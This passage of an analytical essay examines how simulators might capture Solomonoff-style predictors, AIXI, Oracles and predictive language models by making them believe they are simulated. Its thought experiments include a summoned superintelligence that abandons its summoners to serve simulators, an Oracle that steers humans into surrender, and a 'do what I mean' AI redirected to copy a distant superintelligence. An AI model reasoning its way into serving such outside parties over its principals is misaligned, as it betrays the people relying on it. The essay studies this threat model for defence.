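The quiet moment then eliminates only those 200,000 histories, because nothing happens at that moment in the histories with a later intervention either. After 5,000 quiet moments, the simulated histories still outnumber the real one by a billion to one. The chance of an intervention at the next moment has risen to 1 in 5,000, since fewer dates remain. It reaches 50% at the second-last moment and almost 100% at the last. Over all 10,000 moments, the forecasts add up to about 9.8 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for the reasoner that counts observers.

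Wei Dai is right, then, that a quiet past may hardly reduce the predictor's confidence that it is simulated. But its forecast depends on how the simulators' weight is spread over possible dates. For it to be 99% sure of an intervention at a particular moment, simulations with that date must have 99 times the weight of all the explanations that predict quiet, including simulations with later dates. If the moment passes quietly, that weight is lost, which reduces the simulators' lead by about 6.6 bits. A lead of a trillion to one is about 40 bits, enough for six such failed forecasts. Restarting simulations lets the simulators cover more dates, but it doesn't reduce the weight needed for each forecast.

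### Why the method of prediction matters

An approximation of the universal predictor could do much worse if it relied on its single best explanation instead of averaging over all of them. Suppose that 1,000 simulated explanations each predict an intervention at a different moment, and that each has slightly more weight than the true one. If the explanation with the earliest remaining date always has the most weight, a reasoner that relies on the best explanation confidently predicts an intervention 1,000 times in a row, and is wrong each time. A reasoner that averages over the same 1,001 explanations gives those interventions probabilities that add up to about 6.5, which is equivalent to about 6.5 confident false alarms.

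*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) states that, with full Bayesian averaging, the bound on errors grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the truth. When predictions come from the single most probable hypothesis, the bound grows with 1/w. The paper's imitator, which learns to copy a human demonstrator, consults a set of top models and asks the human for help when the models disagree. Its bound resembles the one for the single most probable hypothesis.

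Christiano raised the problem of dates in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper. He imagined N hypotheses about the human, only one of them correct, and N decisions that might be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. At each of the others, exactly one bad hypothesis differs from the rest. The imitator can't tell the decisions apart in advance, so it seems to have to ask the human about all N.

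Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, accepted that the example shows why the number of queries can grow with 1/w, but he found it preposterous as a picture of how learning would begin. If an agent's first observation is a particular paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth will probably have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates a constant fraction of the competing models, the number of errors grows only logarithmically. The difficult period begins later, if at all, when the remaining models could all predict correctly but each deliberately errs at a different time. Cohen argued that the difficulty then depends on the ratio of the correct model's weight to the weight of the treacherous ones. For simulators, that ratio is the inverse of the odds of being simulated, so it again depends on comparing description lengths.

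### Wyeth's counting argument

The simulators of the 10,000 moments gave every date the same weight. They could not do this for infinitely many dates, because the weights of all pointers in a universe add up to at most 1. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth points out that a complete simulated explanation also needs a pointer to the moment of intervention. One can treat the dated explanations as a single hypothesis with fixed physics and an unknown date, and ask how much of its weight lies on dates that have not yet passed.

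Wyeth answers with a counting argument. There are only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten bits, so at most 1,023 moments in all of history can have descriptions that short. Among a million moments, that is about one in a thousand. Moments with short descriptions must therefore become rare, and Predictoria's people should eventually learn that they are not in the kind of simulation where someone intervenes.

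This could happen slowly. Suppose specifying the date takes as many bits as specifying a room number in the endless corridor, so that the first pivotal moment takes 1 bit and the 1,024th takes 21. The dates from the 1,024th moment onwards then have 1/1,024 of the weight between them. If the odds start at a trillion to one in favour of being simulated, they are still about a billion to one after 1,023 quiet moments. They become even only after about a trillion quiet moments, which would take almost three billion years at one a day.

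The reasoner's forecast of an intervention falls much sooner than its belief that it is simulated. At the 1,024th moment, the chance of an intervention is only 1 in 2,048. The total number of false alarms grows by about 0.7 each time the number of quiet moments doubles, and reaches about 27 by the trillionth moment. A reasoner with this prior would be practically certain that it was simulated for most of its existence, and would almost never expect an intervention.

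Hutter derived a similar result for a predictor that has received the same observation n times, such as n sunrises. The probability it gives to a different observation next is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. For most n this is no more than 1/n, but it rises sharply at numbers with short descriptions. The predictor therefore gives a higher probability to doom on day $2^{20}$ than on a typical nearby day. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but defends it by noting that people anticipated major software failures on 1 January 2000 and that eclipses also come at special times. If it is uncertain exactly when the sequence began, the predictor has to average over possible starting points, which smooths out the peaks.

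His formula gives a weaker limit when the data are complicated. In general, the upper limit on the probability of a break is $2^{2\ell-K(n)}$, again up to a constant factor, where ℓ is the length of the shortest program that prints the data so far. For a row of black ravens, ℓ is a few bits. The shorter explanation of the courtyard in the earlier table took 690 bits, so the limit is useless until stating the number of observations takes more than about 1,380 bits. The forecast probability of a break may fall sooner, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The limit on the total number of false alarms still applies.

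A moment that comes late can also have a short description. "When the first superintelligence chooses its successor" is equally long whether that happens in ten years or ten thousand. If simulators care about that moment, the quiet years before it are only weak evidence against being simulated. Wyeth considers the counting argument clear-cut, but thinks it doesn't fully answer the case for capture, because description lengths grow very slowly and worry about Adversaria might affect decisions in Predictoria for many years, particularly around important moments.

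### Threats and promises that nobody has tested

In the cases so far, the simulators intervene regardless of what the reasoner does. If they punish only disobedience, a reasoner that has obeyed at twenty pivotal moments learns nothing from the lack of punishment about whether it is simulated, because it would have gone unpunished whether or not it was. If it had disobeyed even once without consequences, its odds of being simulated would have fallen immediately. The limit on false alarms doesn't help either, because it applies only to what the reasoner observes, and an obedient reasoner never observes what happens after disobedience.

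A promise of reward is easier to test. If the reasoner obeys and no reward arrives, the explanation that predicted it loses weight. Wyeth drew this contrast in the comments on his post and concluded that threats may stay credible longer than incentives.

The commenter he was answering objected that the reasoner may learn too late that a promise has failed. Simulators could promise a later reward for doing something irreversible, such as building a copy of them and handing it all power. The reasoner can't test that promise against its uneventful past, because no reward was due then. If the reward fails to arrive, the reasoner can correct its belief, but it can't take the power back.

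## Whether a reasoner that thinks it is simulated should do what simulators want

Suppose a reasoner has compared the explanations, checked them against its uneventful past, and is 99.9% confident that it is in a simulation whose makers will respond to what it does. It still can't obey them without some idea of what they want. Even if it has some idea, it may care more about what happens in the 0.1% case where it is wrong about being in such a simulation, or it may do better by refusing whatever the makers offer.

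### Working out what the simulators want

Take a choice between actions A and B, and suppose the reasoner has many possible simulators with different wishes. Let $w_i$ be the share of its weight on explanations in which simulator i runs the simulation, and let $r_i$ be how much more simulator i would reward A than B, which is negative if i prefers B. The simulators' combined pull towards A is then

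$$\Delta=\sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

The universal prior weights explanations by description length, so the reasoner can't just count the civilisations on each side. Suppose 1,000 civilisations prefer A and one prefers B, all offer the same reward, and the explanation containing the one that prefers B is 20 bits shorter than each of the others. Each of the 1,000 then has about a millionth of that civilisation's weight, so together they have about a thousandth of it, and B has a much higher expected reward. A simulator that doesn't care about the choice has $r_i=0$ and adds nothing to the sum, whatever its weight.

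Xu argues that the simulators' wishes may not cancel out. The objection is that if simulators have all sorts of preferences, about as many should push any decision one way as the other, and since they can foresee this, they shouldn't bother to push at all. But one simple universe may have most of the influence, as in the example above. Simulators with different values also care about different decisions, so there may be very few universes that are both simple enough to matter and interested in the result of a given decision.

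Even 100 universes with equal weight and conflicting wishes could share their influence by lottery. Xu suggests that each could try to influence any given decision with a probability of 1%. If they draw independently, exactly one acts on about 37% of decisions, none acts on about 37%, and two or more act on about 26%. Xu also mentions acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each keep their side of a bargain because they predict that the others will. Groups of universes might use it to agree on which way to influence decisions.

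The lottery would work on an ideal predictor, which runs every program and therefore knows who won each draw. For a limited reasoner that can't predict the draw, there are still 100 equally likely winners with conflicting wishes, so it has no more reason to choose A than before. The two reasoners also differ without a lottery. If 100 equally weighted simulators each prefer A or B at random, the chance of an exact tie is only about 8%, and the average margin is about 8 simulators, for example 54 to 46. The ideal predictor can act on that margin, but for a reasoner that can't tell which side is ahead, the expected margin is zero and gives it no reason to favor either option.

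The reasoner would have a strong motive to find out how the simulators' influences are distributed, though. In a passage quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wei Dai expects the people of Predictoria to study this instead of assuming that the influences cancel. Wyeth adds in the comments that even simulators who fail to coordinate may have enough in common to push in the same direction.

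Commenters on both Wyeth's post and Matolcsi's object that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any observation, so believing it teaches us nothing about the simulators' values. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and influence, so knowing that someone runs simulations to gain influence doesn't tell us what they want it for. Matolcsi agrees that the inference is speculative, but he expects a superintelligence with a lot of computing power, perhaps running simulations of its own, to learn at least something about which values are common, and he thinks that would be enough.

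A slight difference in what simulators want can decide the reasoner's choice if it has nothing else at stake. Suppose it concludes that simulators with 51% of the weight would give it a reward of 1 for choosing A, and the rest would give it the same reward for choosing B. The expected reward is then 0.02 higher for A, so an otherwise indifferent reasoner should choose A. If it has its own reasons to prefer B by 0.05, it should choose B.

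Matolcsi also thinks all possible simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that estimates how their values are distributed and then serves those values. We could do this without knowing anything else about them. A simulator with little weight would get little from this AI, but more than if we kept the power. Not every possible simulator would want this, though. One commenter imagines that the humans have already won and are running simulations to counteract the capture of AIs like this one. Those humans would want the AI to leave its makers in charge, as would anyone who kept Nelson's promise.

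Simulators might also want the same things as one another for reasons unrelated to us. The draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a "cosmic host", the entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which could be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might converge on the same values. AIs that escape their makers' control might nearly all go wrong in the same way. Members of the host with different goals might coordinate by modelling one another's choices, and even enemies might back a common norm, as two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

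Bostrom presents these as possibilities, alongside a host whose members work against each other. He adds that a simulator might want us to act in a certain way only because some third party will model our choice and respond to it. We could then guess the simulator's ultimate values correctly and still misjudge how it wants us to act. And some simulations may be useless to their makers if the makers interfere, in which case they would not reward us for obeying.

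### Reward on the input, or outcomes in the world

AIXI values a point of reward from simulators exactly as much as a point from the humans who built it. It therefore weights the simulators' wishes by the probability that they supply its inputs, and if it assigns a high probability to that, their wishes dominate its choice.

An agent can have the same problem without a reward channel. A review posted under Xu's essay describes seven wizards who summon a superintelligence to save their world. It has no memories, but it strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. It develops "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations want. It concludes from this that simulators best explain why it finds itself being the summoned one and not, say, a milkmaid. It decides that they are its true summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

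Another commenter doubted that a human mind would do this. A person would come to care about the wizard standing in front of them as well as about "my summoner", and would feel torn when their interests conflicted. The commenter was confident that no argument from metacosmology could make them stab a member of their family. The reviewer asked them to suppose they were highly confident that stabbing their family would bring everyone back to life and send them to heaven, and that refusing would send them all to hell. Surgeons cut people open for their own good, so caring about particular people would not stop someone from being swayed by simulators who control what happens to those people. The commenter replied that it was hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument.

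An agent that cares about how the whole world turns out has another reason to disregard simulators. Suppose it is 99.9% confident that it is simulated. If it is, complying gains it 1 unit of what it values and refusing gains nothing. If it isn't, the decision affects a million times as much, so refusing gains it 1,000,000 and complying gains nothing. The expected values are

$$\text{comply: }0.999\times 1=0.999\qquad\qquad\text{refuse: }0.001\times 1{,}000{,}000=1{,}000$$

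Refusing is about a thousand times better, so the agent, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, acts as though it were not simulated. If AIXI is offered a reward of 1 for complying in the simulation and 1 for refusing in the real world, it complies, because its expected reward is 0.999 for complying and 0.001 for refusing.

A million is about 20 bits, and odds of 999 to one are about 10. Larger odds would reverse the choice. At Wei Dai's trillion to one, or about 40 bits, complying has about a million times the expected value of refusing, even though the stakes in reality are a million times larger. High stakes in reality therefore protect an agent only up to a point. (This is the compliance threshold from Bostrom's proposal, expressed in bits.)

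Simulators who reach odds like that by running more simulations have to spend resources on them. Suppose they run N equally weighted simulations for each real agent, and complying in each one creates 1 unit of something the agent values. The agent complies only if N exceeds a million, and by then the simulations together deliver more than the real agent gives up. Matolcsi relies on this when he says, in the comments on his post, that simulators can hack probabilities but not expected values. They can fill the world with tiny simulations, which makes the agent more likely to be in one, but the agent doesn't care much about what happens there. If they instead create large simulations or promise the agent things in the outer world, he considers it a fair deal.

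A trade with the simulators is fair only if the agent weighs the worlds correctly. If its prior gives the simulators' universe a thousand times too much weight, they can get its cooperation by offering a thousandth of a fair reward. A commenter pointed out that calculating expected value still requires a prior over worlds, and thought that choosing the prior was partly a matter of values, like ethics. Matolcsi thinks there may be an objective measure of how real each world is.

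The assumption that more is at stake in reality can also fail. Matolcsi concedes that decisions in a simulation run from a huge universe could matter more than decisions in a small base reality, because the simulation could itself be very large or its makers could reward their simulated subjects in the outer world. He answers that decisions made directly in the huge outer universe would matter even more, so he still treats base realities as much more important overall. This is plausible but unproven, as is Bostrom's similar assumption about computing power.

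An AI that has to learn what to value, for instance by watching people, faces a further difficulty. If it is in a simulation, the simulators might have invented those people to teach it the simulators' values. If the AI ignored every hypothesis in which it is simulated while it was learning, only its simulated copies would learn the wrong values, and the real one would learn from real people. But it would have to recognise which of its hypotheses involve simulators, and nobody has given a precise rule for that. Weighting by stakes doesn't help either, because the AI doesn't yet know what is at stake.

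### Betting as if unsimulated

Matolcsi applies the argument to himself. He reasons that simulators won't be equally interested in every moment on Earth, so besides simulating the whole planet, they probably run small simulations of a single person at an interesting time, such as when the person is thinking about simulations. Suppose the small simulations contain as many moments of experience as the large ones, and someone is thinking about simulations in one out of 100 moments in the small ones and one out of a million in the large ones. Then the odds are 10,000 to one that a person thinking about simulations is in a small one rather than a large one. When Matolcsi is on the beach, he puts the chance below 50%.

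He was writing about simulations at the time, alone in a small room. His best guess was that he was in one of many short-lived copies that simulators had split off from a larger simulation, and that they would end most of the copies when he finished. He thought there was a decent chance that before that he would see a message in the sky thanking him for his work.

But if a friend had offered him a $100 bet on whether the message would appear, he would have refused. Money is useless to him if the simulation is about to end, and worth very little in one run for fun. In a full simulation of Earth it has some value, since he could use it to help the people there. It is worth most in base reality, where he could use it to reduce the risk of human extinction and so affect a vast future. He therefore says, "I bet as if I was living in base reality", with only small adjustments for simulations whose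 results the simulators take seriously. Even in those, he thinks the main goal for now is for humanity to survive and show that it is worth trading with, which he would aim for anyway.

This argument works for someone who wants to do good on a large scale, but Matolcsi has no good answer for someone selfish. A person who cares only about "this me", and not about copies with the same memories, has no larger stake in base reality to weigh against the likely end of the simulation. Matolcsi suspects that this kind of selfishness isn't coherent, though he thinks a person can coherently care more about beings who are more like them. Many people care about what happens to them in particular, so his argument doesn't give everyone a reason to behave as they ordinarily would.

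Wei Dai once took much the same view. In 2010 he argued that you should consider yourself to be all of your copies and choose for all of them at once, rather than assign a probability to being each one. If the unsimulated copy's choices have the most important and far-reaching consequences, you may then act mostly as if it were the only copy.

About fifteen years later, he wrote that he had come to give roughly equal importance to influencing the multiverse through his simulated copies and through his unsimulated ones. He now thought that some universes probably have vastly more computing power than ours, so more simulations contain him than he had supposed. He also thought that simulators might have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, such as trade, curiosity about aliens, entertainment or collecting philosophical ideas. He had been lucky in life in ways that seemed more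 likely in a simulation. He also believed that civilisation was handling the arrival of AI badly, which made influence over base reality worth less. He thinks and writes for possible simulators as an additional audience, and hopes that some of them will find his ideas useful or interesting even if people here largely ignore them.

That requires very little of him, because humans can also read an essay written for simulators. He doesn't need a precise theory of what simulators want, and he doesn't have to give up anything in base reality to please them. The equal weighting would be much harder to accept if the two audiences wanted opposite things. When someone asked what had convinced him about the more powerful universes, he said it was only his best guess and that all of this is very difficult to reason about.

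Bostrom suggests that we might have moral reasons to comply, apart from any reward. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. The cosmic host might also know more about morality than we do. But unless its members tell us what they think, we may be able to learn their moral opinions only through our own moral thinking, so in practice this may mean being humbler about our conclusions.

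### Refusing on principle

Suppose simulators who want to influence a reasoner must use 1 unit of computing power to simulate it, and controlling the real reasoner's decision would be worth 1,000 units to them. Simulating it is worthwhile if the chance that it gives in is above one in a thousand. If they can predict that it will never give in, they have no reason to simulate it for this purpose. Refusing most of the time doesn't remove the incentive, because a reasoner that gives in 1% of the time is still worth 10 units to them on average, ten times what the simulation uses.

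The policy of refusing has this benefit only if simulators can foresee it. Once the simulation is running, a single refusal can't undo it and might bring punishment. This matters for an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects. One commenter on Wyeth's post imagines such an agent learning that the typical alien civilisation has provably promised to run trillions of simulations of it and reward the copies that obey. If the agent works out that 99.9% of its copies are in such simulations, obeying is rational by its own standards, because obeying causes the reward in those simulations. Wyeth questioned how the agent would reach 99.9%, because running a trillion simulations doesn't multiply a civilisation's weight by a trillion.

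Another commenter blamed the agent's decision theory. The commenter argued that simulators will try to invade an agent's prior only if the agent would then do what they want, so the agent should be one that would refuse. The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not also take a second, smaller prize. An agent that takes only the closed box, and treats its choice as linked to the prediction, gives a low probability to the predictor having expected it to take both. In the same way, an agent that refuses to obey simulators could give a low probability to being in a simulation designed to make it obey.

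The objection was that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. To reason about Omega or about simulators, it must already have a model of its situation. That model comes from its prior, which the simulators might have corrupted. To the agent, their influence would look like facts about the world. The agent can't decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that simulators have manipulated them, since that would be another belief.

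The defender of refusal then tried to write the idea down. Let O be the agent's observations, q the real world, and $q_M$ a world in which a being M simulates those observations in order to influence the agent. M is a threat when $P(q_M\mid O)>P(q\mid O)$. But M runs the simulation only if it expects to gain influence. Let L be the supposition that the agent's decision procedure takes no account of M's simulation. Then

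$$P(q_M\mid O,L)=0$$

and an agent that reasons this way has nothing to fear from M. The objector asked what L meant. An agent has to trust its own world model when it chooses an action, so what would it mean not to take part of that model into account? The objector suggested leaving simulators out of it and imagining that the agent's world model, a black box, suddenly predicts that most available actions lead to a utility of −10¹⁰. The agent then has nobody to refuse.

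The defender called L a logical counterfactual and conceded that nobody has formalised it. To evaluate "if I refused", the agent has to suppose that its own decision procedure outputs "refuse", and then change everything that depends on that output, including the predictions of beings who have never met it. But the procedure is a fixed computation. If it outputs "comply", then "it outputs refuse" is mathematically false, like "7 is even", and there is no agreed way to decide what else would be true if it were true. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help, because it isn't defined when the condition has probability zero. Nobody has shown how an agent could get these counterfactuals from a predictor such as Solomonoff's, either.

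Part of the defender's idea works without logical counterfactuals. Suppose a program runs a universe whose inhabitants can predict the agent. If they predict that it would refuse, they don't simulate it, so the program doesn't output the agent's observations and gets no weight in the agent's beliefs. Being disposed to refuse can therefore reduce the weight of simulated explanations through ordinary updating. But this only helps an agent that really would refuse. AIXI maximises expected reward, so simulators can foresee that it will take a good enough offer, and it can't make them predict otherwise. The zero in the equation is also too strong, because M might predict the agent badly, and others might simulate the same observations for research or amusement and still reward or punish what they see.

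Switching to updateless decision theory lets the agent adopt refusal as a policy, but it has a drawback. Wyeth notes that a causal decision theorist considers only the universe it believes it is in, so experience can correct its mistakes. An updateless agent evaluates its policy by its prior, so it still gives weight to universes that its observations have ruled out. If the inhabitants of one of those universes would reward its obedience here enough, it may obey them even though it knows it is not in their universe.

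Even with a theory of refusal, the agent would need to decide what to refuse. Matolcsi would like to make deals with simulators in which we get a fair share, without being tricked into giving up everything. A natural test is to refuse whenever the agent would be better off if the simulators had never expected it to respond. By that test, it should refuse to give in to threats of punishment. In his dispute with Matolcsi, Nate Soares argued that some AIs should treat even a reward as a threat. Suppose an AI cares about how its copies fare on average, and would control a whole galaxy if nobody simulated it. A billion simulated copies, each rewarded with one planet, would lower that average, so the AI does better if simulators expect it to refuse and therefore never simulate it. An AI that cares only about the total number of planets its copies control has no such reason to refuse.

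Xu considers what would happen if whole civilisations refused to use the universal prior for decisions. Our reasoning is evidence about how others reason, so if we distrust the prior and refuse to use it, civilisations in other universes may do the same, and then nobody has anything to gain by influencing it. This fails if some civilisation doesn't notice the danger or can't coordinate with the rest. Xu imagines one with so much computing power that it can start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovers it. Even if everyone understands the danger, the prior is safe to use when nobody is trying to influence it, and once people start using it for important decisions, simulators have a reason to influence it again.

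## How predictors without goals of their own are captured

A pure predictor doesn't choose actions and has no goals, so simulators can't threaten or reward it. They can still capture it if people rely on its forecasts. The predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation, so it forecasts what the simulators would do there. People in the real world then act on that forecast.

A wrong forecast about the courtyard would do little damage. But if people ask a predictor which of two choices will turn out better, and act on its answer, simulators can influence the decision by running enough simulations in which the choice they prefer turns out well.

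A commenter on Matolcsi's post compared this to a betting market. If people use the market's prices to make an important decision, some bettors may care more about the decision than about their winnings, and bet to move the price. Wrong predictions reduce the weight the predictor gives to simulators, as bad bets lose bettors money, so simulators have a reason to keep their simulations accurate until a decision they care about comes up.

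### An honest Oracle and a border dispute

In Matolcsi's story, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always honestly gives its best prediction of what people will observe after a decision. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

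By any normal calculation, war is the better choice, because the humans would almost certainly win and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But the Oracle, the narrator who remarked on how rare pivotal moments are in base reality, has already concluded that it is probably in a low-compute simulation of itself alone, made to influence real Oracles that reason the same way.

The Oracle then tries to infer what the simulators want by predicting which kinds of civilisation are common. Human values turn out to be unusual, and the aliens' values are closer to those of most civilisations, though it could have been the other way round. The simulators therefore probably want the aliens to win territory. In their simulations, they would show the Oracle a disapproving President after a war and an approving one after a surrender. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will disapprove of a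 war and approve of a surrender, and the humans surrender.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that in the real world the President would approve with a probability of 90% after a war and 20% after a surrender. Suppose also that the Oracle is 99% sure it is in a simulation whose makers always favour the aliens. Its forecasts of approval are

$$\text{war: }0.99\times 0+0.01\times 0.9=0.009$$

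$$\text{surrender: }0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0.2=0.992$$

The Oracle doesn't have to be nearly so sure that it is in such a simulation. With these figures, it predicts that approval is more likely after a surrender than after a war once it thinks the chance of this exceeds about 41%. If the real probabilities of approval were 52% after a war and 50% after a surrender, a chance of 2% would be enough. Simulators can therefore influence close decisions much more easily than clear ones.

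As with an otherwise indifferent reasoner, a slight lean in the simulators' wishes can change the Oracle's answer. If the Oracle thinks there is a 51% chance that the simulators favour the aliens and a 49% chance that they favour the humans, its forecasts are about 0.494 for war and 0.507 for surrender. But a lean this slight changes the answer only if the Oracle is more than 97% sure that it is simulated.

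One commenter objected that the Oracle makes an elementary error in concluding that it is simulated, and that it then oddly tries to maximise its reward, the approval of a simulated President. Matolcsi replied that the conclusion is not an error, because most beings like the Oracle in the story really are in simulations, and that the Oracle is honestly reporting what it expects to observe, not trying to win anyone's approval.

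Another commenter said that the Oracle is defective because it predicts well in simulated worlds and terribly in the real one. This is a fair complaint about what the humans built, since they needed the real Oracle to be right. But if there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, a different answer would make the average Oracle less accurate, because the current answer is right for the million and probably wrong only for the real one.

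They also have little chance to discover the error in time. Since they never fight the war, they can't find out that the forecast for it was wrong. They may learn after ten years that the President regrets the surrender, but by then the aliens will already hold the territory.

Matolcsi calls the story mostly a fun thought experiment. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to build an AI that honestly reports such probabilities, and he doesn't expect training to produce one.

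### The Oracle and the humans have different evidence

One of Matolcsi's two explanations of what went wrong is that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence about where they are. If both were equally likely to be in a simulation that rewards surrender, following the Oracle might not be so bad, because the humans would presumably want the reward too.

In the story, a poor farmer on the border protests as the aliens take over his planet. He asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. He thinks he is more likely to be in base reality, or in a full simulation run for another purpose. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. But simulators trying to fool the Oracle would only have to produce the one sentence it hears from him.

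Suppose there is one real world, one full simulation of it, and a million simulations that contain only the Oracle. If every copy counts equally, the Oracle should be 99.9998% confident that it is in an Oracle-only simulation. There are only two copies of the farmer, so he should put the chance that he is real at 50%. Neither has made a mistake, and talking won't make them agree. The farmer knows from his own experience that he isn't in an Oracle-only simulation, while the Oracle receives only a report of that experience, which simulators could have fabricated.

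A commenter doubted that such simulations would take few resources if they had to be detailed, convincing and self-consistent. An Oracle with access to all of humanity's records would be harder to fool than one that receives a few questions by text. To produce consistent records, simulators might have to simulate much of the world they describe, including the farmer, and the Oracle's estimate would then be closer to the farmer's.

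### The humans asked for a probability

Matolcsi thinks the bigger problem is that the humans asked for a probability when they cared about expected value. If the Oracle assumed that all the humans exist along with it, simulators could respond by simulating everyone on Earth. That would still take few resources relative to the value of influencing a whole universe's future, and many pivotal decisions will probably come before a civilisation has spread far from home. The Oracle and the humans would then agree that they were probably simulated, and the Oracle would still forecast approval for surrender.

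The humans needed to weight possibilities by their stakes, the same reasoning that leads Matolcsi to bet as if he lived in base reality. The border affects large parts of the real universe, but in a simulation that takes little compute, it affects only what happens on the simulators' computer.

Take the Oracle's earlier numbers, and suppose that the decision matters a million times as much in reality as in a simulation. The importance-weighted totals are

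$$\text{war: }0.99\times 1\times 0+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000\times 0.9=9{,}000$$

$$\text{surrender: }0.99\times 1\times 1+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000\times 0.2\approx 2{,}001$$

War is now clearly better. Dividing both totals by the combined weight of about 10,001 gives 0.90 and 0.20, almost exactly what the Oracle would have forecast if it had not considered simulations. The Oracle still assigns a 99% probability to being simulated, but the simulations hardly affect the result.

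With these numbers, war is the better choice if the real decision matters at least about 141 times as much as a simulated one. The Oracle can't infer that ratio from its observations alone, because it could see the same scene of an approving President in a small simulation or in a world with a vast future. The people asking the question have to decide how much each case matters to them.

### Goals that refer to the causes of inputs

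Some AIs have goals but depend on a prediction to work out what those goals are. The Arbital article that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed gives the example of an AI designed to "do what I mean". This AI identifies its programmers as the people typing its instructions, models them, and tries to do what they really wanted. Its goal refers to whatever caused the keystrokes, which the AI has to infer. The superintelligence that the wizards summoned similarly inferred that simulators were its true summoners.

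Suppose the programmers ask the AI to cure a disease. A distant superintelligence simulates 9,999 copies of the AI, which receive the same keystrokes from simulated programmers. The simulated programmers want the AI to cure the disease and then build a copy of the superintelligence. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, it should be 99.99% confident that its programmers want the superintelligence copied. The real programmers' keystrokes and wishes haven't changed, but the AI now thinks its programmers are probably simulated.

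According to the Arbital article, this attack should work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its inputs using naturalised induction, which treats the reasoner as part of the world it is reasoning about, or something similar.
2. The AI thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
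3. The AI's goals are set up so that someone can change what it tries to do by changing its beliefs about its environment.

The second condition is needed because the superintelligence can't send our AI any signal. It can influence our AI only through our AI's own model of it. An agent with a logical decision theory treats any predictions others make of its decision as depending on what it decides. A superintelligence that reasons this way can conclude that if it runs the simulations, an AI that models it well will expect them and change its beliefs. By running simulations that take little of its compute, it might gain control of everything our civilisation could ever reach.

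A pure predictor changes its forecast only if it expects the simulators to show it something the real world wouldn't. The "do what I mean" AI can change its goal even if it expects the same inputs whether or not it is simulated, because the simulated programmers' true wishes don't have to appear in those inputs. For this AI, an uneventful past is no evidence against being simulated. Christiano's hope that an AI would learn from repeated false predictions doesn't help, since this AI might never make a false prediction.

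### Language models and their cameras

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses anthropic capture as a risk for language models. It considers the possibility that a large language model might predict what certain "cameras" will show. A camera here is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data, including what people write online and what developers collect and filter out. Such a predictor forecasts observations, which may differ from the facts. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a security camera, a correct forecast of the camera's output still shows a diamond.

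One proposal for getting useful work from a predictive model is to condition it, which means giving it an observation and asking what else one would observe in a world where that observation was made. For example, one could show it a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To answer, the model would have to predict the research in between.

If a predictive model assigns a high probability to its training data having come from a simulation, it might predict that the simulators will suddenly change the world. Hubinger and colleagues worry that future malign AIs could use simulations this way to make the model output almost anything. The model might give simulations a high probability from the start, for instance because it predicts that a malign superintelligence will run many of them. Conditioning the model on an unlikely observation might also raise this probability.

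Whether this happens depends on the model's notion of its cameras. A model with a fixed notion treats its data as coming from a specific physical process, such as a particular company collecting text from the internet. It may be uncertain about some details, but it predicts only what that process will record. If its notion is correct, it won't predict what a simulated camera somewhere else would show, because that is a different camera. A model with an uncertain notion considers many possible sources for its data, including a simulation, and tries to infer the right one, as a Solomonoff inductor does.

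As long as no simulator has interfered with the training data, both kinds of model can predict it equally well, so good training performance doesn't show which kind the developers have built. One aim of *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, the part of this work about training, is a fixed, physical understanding of the cameras.

For a model with an uncertain notion, there is a limit to how unlikely an observation developers can safely condition on. Let b be the probability that the model gives to being in a simulation beforehand, m the chance that the simulators would produce the observation, and ε the chance that it would occur in the real world. After conditioning, the odds of being simulated are

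$$\text{odds}=\frac{b\,m}{(1-b)\,\varepsilon}$$

Let b be one in a thousand, and suppose the simulators know what the developers will ask for and always produce it, so that m = 1. If the observation has a one in ten chance of occurring in reality, the model's probability of being simulated rises only to about 1%. If it has a one in a million chance, the odds become about 1,000 to one in favour of simulation. The odds are even when ε is about equal to b, so developers have to keep ε well above b. If the simulators produced the right observation only one time in a thousand, ε could be a thousand times smaller before the odds became even.

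This is a serious restriction, because the most valuable requests are often for something unlikely, such as a complete solution to making AI safe. Hubinger and colleagues find a similar limit where the model predicts that a malign superintelligence may already exist in its world. Developers could loosen that limit by restricting both training and questions to a time when such an AI was less likely to exist. They can't do the same for simulations, because anything they condition on could also happen in one. They could choose more likely observations so that the model is less likely to infer that it is in a simulation, but they would then have less control over what it predicts.

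Asking for results in stages can make the problem worse. Suppose each stage feeds the previous output back in as a new observation and adds an event with a one in a hundred chance. With the same values of b and m, the model assigns a probability of about 9% to being simulated after one stage. After three stages, the combined chance of the events is one in a million, and that probability rises to 99.9%.

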